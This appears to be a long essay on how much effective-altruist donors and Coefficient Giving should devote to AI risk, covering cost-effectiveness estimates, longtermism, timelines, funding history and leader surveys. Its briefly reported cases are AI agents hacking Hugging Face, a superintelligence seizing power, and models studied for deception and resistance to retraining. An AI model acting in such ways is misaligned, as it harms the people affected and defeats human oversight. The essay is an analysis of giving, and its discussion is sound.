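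*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, by Shulman and Thornley, makes a more careful case based on benefits to people now alive, but for government spending. It proposes measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. It assumes they would lower the chance of a disaster killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies value a life saved at $7 million or more. At $7 million, the benefit would be worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after the steepest standard discount for delay. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the cost.

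A donor choosing between charities faces a much harder test. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million people worldwide, so spending $400 billion to do it would cost $80,000 per life. Even with the 0.5-point cut that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, each life would cost $16,000, about three times as much as with bednets. The AI part alone might save lives for far less, since they expect it to cost no more than $10 billion. If it accounted for half of the 0.1-point cut, each life would cost $4,000. But they don't estimate how much of the cut comes from AI work, so their figures make a strong case for public spending but don't show whether a donor would save more lives through AI work or bednets.

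### A minority

A donor can accept a price like $375 for the best AI grants and still give AI a minority of the money, because there may not be many such grants. If a movement with $1 billion finds only $150 million of AI projects that beat its other options, AI should get 15 percent.

Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning, moved his giving to AI risk in 2024. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he quotes a fellow donor, Marcus Abramovitch, who doubted that many existential-risk organisations were short of money and thought several could spend a lot less with about the same results. Dickens basically agreed, but he thought that some groups did need more money and that these were among the most promising, especially in AI policy.

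He was more pessimistic about technical research. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion. If both figures were right, another donation would make almost no difference. But both could be far off, so spending might end up close to what is needed, and then extra money could decide the outcome. In his rough model, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. He had chosen policy before he built the model, so the model is weak support for that choice.

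Another reason to give AI a small share is that the grants could do harm. Dickens believes that the companies that did most to speed up AI all did so in the name of safety. Suppose a grant has a 60 percent chance of reducing risk by some amount and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. A bednet programme may achieve less than hoped, but it is very unlikely to increase malaria.

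Even an uncertain donor may have little reason to spread money across causes. Dickens thought there was only a 65 percent chance that existential-risk work was better, at current funding levels, than his main alternative, long-term work focused on animals, but he still planned to give to AI policy. That is reasonable for one person, whose donation is too small to use up the good opportunities. A movement with the same beliefs would have more reason to divide its money, because its spending is large enough to lower returns and because it may be wary of risking everything on one judgement.

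The scarcity argument also depends on what counts as a good grant. If the best AI projects are 100 times as good as bednets, an AI project one-fiftieth as good as the best is still twice as good as bednets. A funder who rejects it as mediocre is comparing it with other AI projects instead of with other causes, which is the relevant comparison. The case for giving AI a minority therefore requires returns to fall steeply enough that ordinary AI grants become worse than ordinary grants elsewhere. This case is strongest for donors who count only people alive today, because on their view AI's lead is small enough that falling returns could erase it.

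### About half

Half is a natural answer for someone who is unsure about ethics. Suppose a donor finds two moral views equally plausible. On one, the loss of all future generations would be an immense tragedy, and AI work is by far the best use of money. On the other, only people alive today count, and bednets are a somewhat better buy because the cheapest ways to reduce AI risk already have funding. Splitting the money puts half toward the most important problem in the world if the first view is right, and loses little if the second is right, since AI work would then be only slightly worse than bednets.

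This argument doesn't require valuing the future at trillions of lives. In the comment on falling returns, the newsletter writer thought "moderate weight on longtermism" was enough to make existential risk look like the top priority. He guessed that future generations would need to matter at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. Many people who would reject a calculation involving 10²⁴ future lives might accept that weighting.

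But if such high stakes are the reason to give AI so much, it is hard to see why the donor should stop at half. Averaging value across the two views would send nearly everything to AI. The case for half therefore rests mostly on an extra premise: worldview diversification, or some other rule against giving a view more money because its stakes are larger.

The split also depends on how much good AI donations do. If the next dollar given to AI would still save lives at $375 each, even someone who counts only present people should prefer AI to bednets, and AI should get much more than half. But biosecurity and other work on the long-run future would take some of the longtermist half, leaving AI with less than 50 percent. Giving half to AI therefore suits a donor who thinks AI is clearly the best longtermist cause but slightly worse than the alternatives when only present people count.

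### Most

The oldest philosophical argument for giving most of the money to longtermist causes starts from the size of the future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare should try above all to maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Greaves and MacAskill defend a more general thesis, strong longtermism. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next century or so.

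Their case for AI uses deliberately cautious numbers. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and they guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would avert at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the total risk by 0.001 percentage points. The number of lives this saves depends on how many people the future would otherwise contain. The last row below applies the same assumptions to a population projection that Thorstad cites, in which birth rates stay low and the population gradually shrinks.

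| Expected future lives | What the estimate assumes | Lives saved per $100 spent on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Some chance of space settlement or digital minds | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | A minute chance of settling the solar system | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | Life on Earth only, for about a million years | 100 |
| 3 × 10¹⁰ | Permanently low birth rates | 0.03 |

Bednets save about 0.025 lives per $100 by Greaves and MacAskill's figures. Spending on AI risk is 4,000 times as effective if there are 10¹⁴ future lives, but about as effective as bednets in the last row. Demographers' projections can therefore erase nearly all the advantage of AI spending even if ethical assumptions stay the same. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, every figure in the last column is 50 times higher, so the projections erase less of the advantage. But the whole column depends on a guess that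 $1 billion averts 1 percent of catastrophes, which no experiment supports.

AI matters especially to this argument because its effects could be permanent. A superintelligent system that seized power, or a dictator who used one to stay in power, might rule for as long as civilisation lasted. Such a future could be vast and still go badly, perhaps for digital minds as well as people. This possibility partly answers Thorstad, who models every existential catastrophe as extinction. Work on AI could improve a long future as well as make one more likely. But that improvement would be worth less if the population stayed small or a later catastrophe occurred.

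Strong longtermism is a claim about the best use of additional resources now, so it doesn't imply that AI should keep receiving most of them as spending grows. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure the thesis would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version, not a more expansive view about how much to invest in longtermist priorities. They don't firmly conclude which version is more plausible. Effective altruism spends far less than a tenth of world income, so it could give nearly everything to AI without reaching that level. A shortage of capable people and organisations is a more immediate constraint.

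The other argument for giving most is that AI might kill everyone within a few years. Nearly all the victims would be people alive now, so the argument does not depend on distant generations. Older forecasts made a catastrophe that soon seem unlikely. Ord's 10 percent risk combined a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrived, and researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds of such AI by 2059.

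People in the movement have since come to expect human-level AI much sooner. Many now think it is more likely than not within twenty years, and many of those say ten. In 2024 Dickens thought it possible but unlikely that AI would transform the world within five years. He noted that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believed human-level AI could arrive in one or two years.

If human-level AI is practically certain this century and Ord's 20 percent chance of catastrophe still applies, the risk doubles and the price in the worked example falls from $375 to about $188 per life. If AI arrives early, the discount for people who would have died of other causes first also disappears. But donors would have only a few years to act. Training researchers or building an institution may take longer, and money that could remove 1 percent of the risk over 30 years might remove far less in three.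 If the money had a hundredth of the assumed effect, saving a life would cost almost $19,000 even with the doubled risk. Short timelines therefore support giving most of the money to AI only if donors can still find projects that work quickly.

### Whether short timelines make other causes pointless

Some people go further and argue that the coming changes make all other work nearly worthless. Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined three versions of this argument and rejected each as a general rule.

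Inventing a solution is only part of solving a problem, which weakens the optimistic argument that donors needn't act because a well-behaved superintelligence will soon cure malaria and end factory farming. Effective HIV drugs already exist, yet American political decisions have dismantled much of the system that delivered them, leading to an estimated 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. An AI system might design cheap cultured meat, but companies would still have to build the factories, legislators would have to permit the product and shoppers would have to want it. Meat producers could also use AI to make factory farming more profitable. One reader thought that rich investors and better designs might shorten construction to a couple of years. The researchers agreed that building factories was not the main obstacle and worried more about the law and people's tastes.

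In the pessimistic version, AI kills everyone and nothing else will have mattered. That possibility reduces the value of other work only in proportion to its probability. If the chance that everyone dies soon after a donation is 10 percent, the effective cost of saving a life with bednets rises from $5,500 to about $6,100. At 50 percent, it rises to $11,000. The researchers compared AI with nuclear war, which could also wipe out the benefits of most other work, although few people want to fund only its prevention.

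In the last version, donors should save their money until the upheaval is over, because today's plans may soon be obsolete. Rethink Priorities replied that a cause can lose its experts and organisations while donors wait. Deep uncertainty about the future also weakens many AI safety plans, because a law or research method designed for today's systems may not suit later ones.

These replies rebut the claim that other causes are useless, but donors rarely need to believe that claim to favor AI. Another reader pointed out that AI work could be more valuable than other causes even if those causes kept all their value, a comparison the researchers had deliberately left out. The researchers' doubts about a sudden transformation would also be less convincing if AI soon surpassed the best human researchers, although it would still be unclear how quickly governments, farms and hospitals would change.

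Short timelines make a large difference to the value of some projects. A bednet handed out this year protects a child this year, but a study of how to reorganise a country's clinics over two decades is a poor investment if AI transforms medicine within three years. A campaign to outlaw a new AI-driven method of intensive farming may become more valuable, because the method will be much harder to ban once the industry has invested in it.

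## What the largest funder said it would do

Coefficient Giving has had to decide how much to spend in light of these arguments, and it has explained many of its decisions in public. The record begins before the organisation existed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy, accepted in a piece for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. But he did not see the Singularity Institute, the main charity working on it, as a strong opportunity for donors. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to work out how to build a superhuman AI whose goals were compatible with human values.

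### Why GiveWell turned down the Singularity Institute

Donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend it. As he understood the institute's case, someone might build an AI vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. Nobody would be able to stop it from pursuing its goal, and almost any goal not designed with great care would lead it to wipe out humanity. Researchers therefore needed a theory of safe or "Friendly" goals before anyone built the machine.

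Karnofsky doubted that such a theory could ever be reliable enough to use. He imagined that the institute had built its AI, had a formal argument that the goals were safe, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90 percent, because the institute would be risking the world on a complicated theory that nobody had tested by experiment. Cryptographers have decades of practice at proving systems secure, yet they still find mistakes in the proofs or discover that they defined "secure" wrongly.

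Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the AI might not need goals. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such software a tool. An agent does the same calculation and then acts on the result itself. Since choosing an action and executing it are separate steps, he argued, programmers could leave out the second. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, and he expected advanced AI to do so by default. Researchers could then use a powerful tool to study safety before anyone had to trust an agent. If he was right, the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind of system.

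He also thought the institute's scenario was too specific, because specialised AI might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He saw a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

In the rest of the essay, Karnofsky criticized the charity itself for having few impressive endorsements, publishing little for its size and seeming reluctant to set itself tests that it could fail. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument for much the same reason as the critics of Bostrom's calculation, and noted that the charity's most prominent people rejected it too.

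Karnofsky still considered existential risk a relatively promising area for philanthropy. He suggested that donors committed to it put their money in a fund earmarked for existential risk and wait for better organisations. For someone donating in 2012, his advice on AI came close to recommending no donations that year.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in print. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described comprehensive changes already under way. The disagreement over tool AI remained. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide what to learn and how to think. He and Muehlhauser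 added that tool AI would have its own safety problems. Karnofsky replied that Muehlhauser had shown how valuable it would be to solve the problem but not how likely a donor was to help solve it.

The prediction about tools has held up poorly. Berger and Oehlsen point out in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that AI agents can now operate a computer for some tasks without supervision. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that a swarm of them hacked the developer hub Hugging Face in July 2026. Karnofsky's preference for experiment over theory has held up better. Researchers now study deception and resistance to retraining in working models, which is much closer to the experimental work he wanted than to a proof checked by 100 experts.

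### How AI became a priority

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had reversed his advice. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that AI would be a major priority that year. He rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within 20 years.

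Open Philanthropy planned a bigger "bet" on AI than on any other cause that year, though not necessarily in money, because it wasn't sure it would find any very large grants to make. The announcement did not include a budget share for AI. The planned investment was largely of attention, because Karnofsky wanted to understand the key issues quickly so that the organisation could give well later.

That September he described his change of mind in a post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His view of experts had changed most. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic so important must have a community of qualified people who understood it. Since almost none of them endorsed the institute's arguments, he inferred that they knew of strong objections they weren't bothering to publish. His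 best guess was that the unpublished objection involved tools and agents.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly had no concrete reason to dismiss the risk, but were uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious. Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication and thought its message very similar to what the institute had been saying for years, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, it received much favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's goals with human values was a real problem. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he concluded that there were no strong hidden objections.

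Technical progress also weakened his argument. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behavior, seemed to make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had pictured a tool that would show users its reasoning, but deep learning produced systems whose reasoning was very hard to inspect.

Karnofsky was persuaded of the danger but unsure whether to fund work on it. He worried that whatever had convinced him had also convinced other donors, and that the cause was no longer neglected. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research. Over 2015, Open Philanthropy helped fund a grant competition run by the institute and hired a researcher, Daniel Dewey, to survey the field. Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner. By the end of this work, he saw the cause as an outstanding opportunity.

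Karnofsky's account is unusually frank, and it helps explain why the recommended share rose. But much of what moved him was learning that experts' silence meant less than he had thought. He lost a reason for doubt, but he still didn't know how much a grant would reduce the risk, the number that matters most in the calculations above. He had also grown closer to the people who had been making the argument. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, the philosopher quoted earlier on humanity's long-run survival, who had joined Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky judged that his changing social circle had been a relatively minor influence. Outsiders cannot check this, and people are often poor judges of what persuaded them.

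### The January 2018 plan

Open Philanthropy first stated its intentions as percentages in January 2018, when it published its plan to divide capital among worldview buckets. The plan used both percentages of its capital and yearly dollar amounts.

| Purpose | What Open Philanthropy expected to recommend |
|---|---|
| All longtermist buckets together | Probably at least 50 percent of all available capital |
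| "Straightforward charity", probably GiveWell's recommendations | Something like 10 percent of available capital |
| Policy-oriented causes | At least $50 million a year for at least the next five or so years |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year for the same period |
| Farm animal welfare | A substantial amount, no smaller than the existing commitment |
| AI risk | No figure |

The 50 percent covered every longtermist cause, and Open Philanthropy's examples included biosecurity, better decision-making in general, and international peace and cooperation. The plan allowed most of that money, or very little of it, to go to AI.

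It was also a share of the capital, to be spent over decades, so nobody could tell from a single year's grants whether Open Philanthropy was keeping to its plan. In 2018 its grants totaled a little over $100 million a year, so the minimums for policy and science would have used up nearly all of that unless some grants also counted towards a longtermist bucket.

Open Philanthropy thought its figures were reasonably likely to guide its giving over the next one to five years but could easily change. It expected to be fairly confident about how to divide its giving only when that giving peaked, which could be more than ten years away. Good Ventures, which supplied the money, said it expected to favour the long term because an extremely large number of people might live in the future if humanity avoids catastrophe, and because recent advances in powerful technologies had made the present an unusually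 good time to reduce the danger.

Later that year, in EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky listed AI's share among the questions his staff were still trying to answer.

They had, however, found a benchmark that other grants in the longtermist bucket would have to beat. Research into developing vaccines and treatments faster during a disastrous pandemic could absorb almost unlimited money. They estimated that it could absorb over $10 billion and would cost $245 trillion per extinction prevented. With about 7 billion people alive, that is $35,000 per life, several times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Faster vaccines would also save people in lesser pandemics, and Karnofsky thought the cost per death averted was roughly similar to that of GiveWell's top charities. He stressed that the analysis was very questionable, and he expected most longtermist grants to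 do better.

The benchmark limited AI's share because AI funding would stop growing once the next AI grant did less good than pandemic research. A donor could agree with every figure in the 2018 plan and still want most of the longtermist half to go to biosecurity.

### Rebalancing the two portfolios

By 2024 Open Philanthropy described its work as two portfolios: Global Health and Wellbeing, which includes farm animals, and Global Catastrophic Risks, which is mostly AI and biosecurity. It had renamed the second portfolio from "Longtermism" in 2023 because it thought AI and pandemics could also threaten many people in the near future. The new portfolio therefore doesn't correspond exactly to the longtermist buckets of 2018, and its share of the money can't be compared directly with the old 50 percent.

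At the end of 2022, staff began preparing a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz on how to divide money between the portfolios. Alexander Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023, after Karnofsky left the role to work full-time on AI risk. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) reported that the review had concluded that extra money should, on balance, go to catastrophic risks if staff could find good enough grants. Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on them over the next few years.

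Open Philanthropy based part of its reasoning on the logarithmic returns described earlier, which it assumes by default when it lacks clear data. The collapse of FTX had cut its forecast of future money for catastrophic risks by more than half, so under that assumption it expected the next dollar spent on them to do more than twice as much good. The rise of ChatGPT was harder to interpret. Politicians and journalists were now paying attention to AI risk, but few other philanthropists had started funding work on it. New laws and government safety institutes suggested that more progress was possible. The advances in AI also led Berger to expect more dramatic effects from it, though some of his colleagues had expected such advances all along.

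Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar for catastrophic risks after FTX collapsed, and it did not want to lower the bar just to reach the goal of doubling its spending. It estimated that the pool of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50 percent a year, with early signs of a slowdown. If the growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money to other causes, and it had not decided which.

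Berger did not publish either portfolio's actual or recommended share. The shares cannot be calculated from the goal of doubling, because Open Philanthropy also planned to cut its support for GiveWell's charities to $100 million a year while maintaining or expanding its own programmes in areas such as health research and animal welfare. The advice to Tuna and Moskovitz may have contained percentages, but only its broad conclusions are public, along with a promise to revisit the division before the end of 2026.

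Berger also explained that the donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, would now have input into some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) added that other donors with their own preferences supplied about 15 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed. The division of grants among causes therefore reflected "our leadership's unconstrained recommendations" less than it had before. This makes it hard to work out the organisation's ideal AI share from its grants.

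In the same review, Berger said Open Philanthropy had been too slow to fund technical AI safety research, committing roughly $50 million in 2024. The pace was slow because staff had struggled to hire senior grantmakers, had been disappointed by earlier grants, and had not recognised quickly enough that better AI models were making safety research more productive. He left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risk, which would depend partly on whether good projects could absorb the money quickly.

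### The call for other funders

In October 2025 the organisation asked other donors to help. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) offers four reasons why outside money would do unusual good:

- Good Ventures declines some promising grants, such as those to certain conservative groups working on AI policy.
- Many grantees need a variety of donors. A group working on European policy, for instance, benefits from having identifiably European funders.
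- One organisation's mistakes affect the whole field when it controls so much of the money, and independent donors can correct them.
- The field as a whole has too little money. Philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times as much as they spent on AI safety in 2024.

In the last comparison, philanthropic spending on AI safety is about $450 million to $750 million, but a field's small size alone does not show that an additional dollar would do much good there.

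The appeal's strongest claim was that outside donors could typically find AI safety grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. This is plausible. If a grantee wants at most half of its money from Good Ventures, each outside dollar can let it take another dollar from Good Ventures, and a grant that Good Ventures refuses on principle may be far better than the last one it accepts. But the claim only compares AI grants with each other. A donor who thinks Good Ventures' marginal AI grants do as much good per dollar as bednets should prefer the recommended grants, but one who thinks they do a tenth as much should still buy bednets, since even a fivefold improvement would make the AI grants only half as good. The source also had an interest in making this claim, because it advises the donors it was trying to attract.

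Two weeks later the organisation renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI", to cover more than preventing disasters. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), the vast majority of the work it funded was still aimed at catastrophic risk. The wider scope makes the programme's total a slightly less exact measure of spending on existential risk.

### Scaling up in 2026

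Berger spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and wellbeing, and at first he doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He describes his change of view in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026. He had half expected AI progress to slow each year, but it hadn't, and he was struck that people who expected human-level AI soon had been much more accurate than he had. Berger changed his mind mainly because of what AI systems could do, whereas Karnofsky had changed his after watching how experts reacted to an argument.

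Even so, he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Staff could spend their time enlarging grants to existing organisations or creating new organisations that could use far more money in later years, and he preferred the second if they had to choose. He wrote that the organisation tries to equalise marginal returns within causes and "sometimes across cause areas", and that it still faced some zero-sum choices between worldviews, which suggests that no single formula determines AI's share.

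The caution did not last the year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure. Commitments in August alone slightly exceeded the 2025 total. The largest AI safety grant in the organisation's history, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. Staff approved another grant, $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into the field, 12 days after first speaking with its founder.

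Coefficient Giving was in a hurry mainly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years. It also expected new donors to enter the field, and it wanted organisations to be large enough to use their gifts well. If a charity needs two years to hire and expand, a grant today makes a later donor's gift more useful. Expected money from others can therefore be a reason to give more to a cause now, although in the simple model of outside funding it is a reason to give less.

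Coefficient Giving said that staff time was the main limit on its impact and that it would keep scaling as long as it found opportunities worth backing. It did not set a target share or a ceiling for AI. AI's share cannot be calculated from the $1 billion without the organisation's total for the year. Giving to global health and farm animal welfare was also growing significantly.

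## What movement leaders recommended in surveys

In surveys, some of Coefficient Giving's staff and leaders of other organisations have said what percentage of resources should go to AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism collected most of these answers from people it invited to a private meeting of senior figures, called the Leaders Forum in 2019, the Coordination Forum in 2020, and the Meta Coordination Forum in 2023 and 2024. On average, respondents wanted AI to get about 30 percent of the movement's resources in 2019, 28 percent in 2020, 47 percent in 2023 and 27 percent in 2024.

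Leaders' survey answers shifted towards AI after the release of ChatGPT and shifted back within about a year, but much of this could be because the organisers changed both the question and the guest list.

### The first surveys compared funds

80,000 Hours ran the earliest surveys, which asked how valuable donations were instead of what share each cause should get. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports how 38 people, most of whom answered at that August's Leaders Forum, compared the four EA Funds. The median respondent thought the Long-Term Future Fund and the fund for building the movement were equally cost-effective, each 10 times as cost-effective as the Animal Welfare Fund and 20 times as cost-effective as the Global Development Fund. Individual views varied over five orders of magnitude. Some of that variation may be error, since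 many people answered one of the harder questions with 1/x when they meant x.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed 37 people, 27 of whom compared the funds. They imagined a $1,000 donation to the community fund and estimated how much money each of the other funds would need to do as much good. A respondent to the 2017 survey had questioned, in a comment on its announcement, how well the sample represented the movement's leaders. In 2018, ten respondents worked on the long-term future and only two on poverty, so 80,000 Hours also wrote to 20 people who had been effective altruists before they joined GiveWell or a charity recommended by GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators, and 13 replied. The table gives each group's median, with the community fund set at 100.

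| Fund | Leaders | Staff in global health and animal welfare | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement building | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Long-term future | 167 | 100 | 100 |
| Animal welfare | 10 | 133 | 23 |
| Global development | 5 | 33 | 10 |

Even the median answer in the second group favored the long-term fund well over global development, so the guest list doesn't fully explain the leaders' preference. Giving each organisation one vote also made little difference. Still, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) acknowledges that leaders might have come to favor the long-term future for bad reasons, such as enjoying counterintuitive arguments, following intellectual fashion or hiring people who already agree with them.

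These ratings don't show what share of giving each cause should get, and the long-term fund wasn't only for AI. In 2017 Nick Beckstead managed both of the top-rated funds, so respondents may partly have been rating him. In 2018 the leaders' median implied that the next dollar did about 33 times as much good in the long-term fund as in global development. In 2019 leaders still wanted global health to get some of the money, with long-term causes getting about five times as much. At the time, global health was receiving roughly twice as much as long-term causes. If returns were logarithmic, a 33-fold advantage from that starting point would justify a split of about 17 to 1 in favor of long-term causes. The two answers are consistent if returns fall somewhat faster, with η at about 1.5, or if leaders had other reasons to spread the money.

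### Four sets of percentages

| Meeting | Respondents | What they divided | AI | All longtermist causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Leaders Forum | 33 of 56 people surveyed | Money, labour and influence | About 30% | 54% |
| 2020 Coordination Forum | Number not published | Resources | 28% | 50% |
| 2023 Meta Coordination Forum | 38 | Resources, by the purpose they should serve | 47% | About 75% |
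| 2024 Meta Coordination Forum | 25 | Money for the AI figure, resources for the longtermist figure | 26.8% | 45.2% |

The 2019 question covered the next five years and defined the movement's resources as some of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the labour and influence of the 1,000 or so most engaged people. The list of causes had two entries for AI, one for advanced AI arriving soon and one for it arriving later. The figure of about 30 percent combines them.

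Respondents may not have thought much about how to move from the existing allocation to their ideal one. They gave wild animal welfare 3.5 percent, which one reader equated to 35 of the 1,000 most engaged people, while the main organisation in that field had eight employees, most of them part-time.

Six of the 33 respondents worked at Open Philanthropy and four at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied existential risk. Animal Charity Evaluators and the Good Food Institute had one each, and the published list of employers included no global health charity. Three members of the Centre's staff had voted on a longlist of possible guests, mainly seeking people who shaped the whole movement's direction. The Centre's director later acknowledged that the staff's own networks had probably biased the choice and that "Leaders Forum" was probably a misleading name.

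A reader commenting on the results of Jamie E and Moss's (2024) survey of ordinary members, in *EA Survey*, objected to using the leaders' low regard for global health as a reason to give it less. The reader wrote that people who promoted global health had historically not been invited.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours defended the 2019 figures in *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core*. He found that the leaders' ideal division roughly matched the top causes of the movement's most engaged members, so the main disagreement was between those members and newer or less involved ones. Others replied that people unpersuaded by longtermism might have drifted away, leaving a core that agreed with its leaders. Todd's comparison doesn't show whether the most engaged members had been persuaded or were simply the ones who stayed.

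The 2020 meeting had a narrower focus and even more staff from longtermist organisations. Its organisers did not officially release the results at the time, but a published summary gives averages of 28 percent for AI and 23 percent for movement building, research into priorities and related work. Biosecurity, global health and broad longtermist work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, averaged 9 percent each, and animal welfare averaged 8 percent.

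### The 2023 peak

In early August 2023 the Centre surveyed people who worked mainly on building and coordinating the movement. Those surveyed included Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger, its head of farm animal welfare, Lewis Bollard, and the philosopher William MacAskill. Of the 45 people sent the survey, 41 replied, and 38 answered the question about causes, which was what percentage of resources should be "in service of" each of six purposes over the next five years.

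| Purpose | Average share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk from AI | 47% | 18 points |
| Helping people in the near term | 14% | 11 points |
| Helping animals in the near term | 12% | 9 points |
| Reducing existential risk from pandemics and biotechnology | 12% | 6 points |
| Improving the long-term future in other ways | 9% | 7 points |
| Reducing other existential risks | 7% | 5 points |

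The standard deviation measures how widely individuals disagreed. If the answers followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of respondents wanted AI to get between 29 and 64 percent of the money, a range that includes both minority and majority shares.

The standard error, which measures how precisely the survey estimates the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. Here that is 17.6 ÷ √38, or about 3 points. The Centre did not draw its guests at random from all the movement's leaders. If it had, this standard error would put the average for all leaders between roughly 41 and 53 percent. Surveying another hundred people chosen in the same way would shrink the standard error without correcting any bias in how they were chosen.

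The calculation also does not account for problems that affect every answer, such as ambiguous wording and haste. The organisers warned that respondents had answered fairly quickly, that the group were not experts in setting priorities, and that people were understandably confused about which work belonged in which category. One respondent thought the right division of funding was very different from the right division of the 1,000 most engaged people.

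Leaders also doubted that the existing list of causes was complete. In 2019 the average respondent gave a 43 percent chance that a cause getting little attention deserved more than 20 percent of the movement's resources. By 2023 the average was 26 percent and the median 10 percent, though several respondents said the question was badly defined. If such a cause exists, at least some of the recommended shares are too high.

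### The 2024 fall

Rethink Priorities helped the Centre and 80,000 Hours survey 25 people at the next Meta Coordination Forum. Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, report the answers to two questions about dividing resources over the next five years. Asked about a few broad areas, respondents gave 45.2 percent to longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks, 23.8 percent to near-term work on animals and 22.6 percent to near-term work on people. Asked how to divide *financial* resources among a longer list of specific causes, they gave 26.8 percent to AI, 15.7 percent to global health, 14.7 percent to farm animal welfare, 10.2 percent to movement building and 8.2 percent to biosecurity. The remaining quarter went to smaller causes, most of which got 3 to 5 percent each.

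Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5 to 45 percent, so even the highest was slightly below the 2023 average. Answers for longtermist causes as a whole ranged from about 25 to 80 percent.

Respondents had 30 minutes for the survey, which also asked them to put dollar values on new hires and estimate the movement's ideal growth. Jessica McCurdy, a respondent, commented that it had felt rushed for such difficult questions, though she thought the results were still informative about the general direction of people's views. Another respondent, Patrick Gruban, felt underprepared. A third commenter suggested asking for the same comparison in several ways to check whether people's answers were consistent. David Moss agreed that this would help but said people already thought the survey was too long.

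### Why the averages moved

Chance differences in who answered are unlikely to explain the fall. If opinions were as widely spread in 2024 as in 2023, the standard error of the 2024 average would be about 3.5 points, and the 20-point fall would be more than four times the standard error of the difference between the two averages. But this calculation cannot show whether people changed their minds or whether the question or the guests changed.

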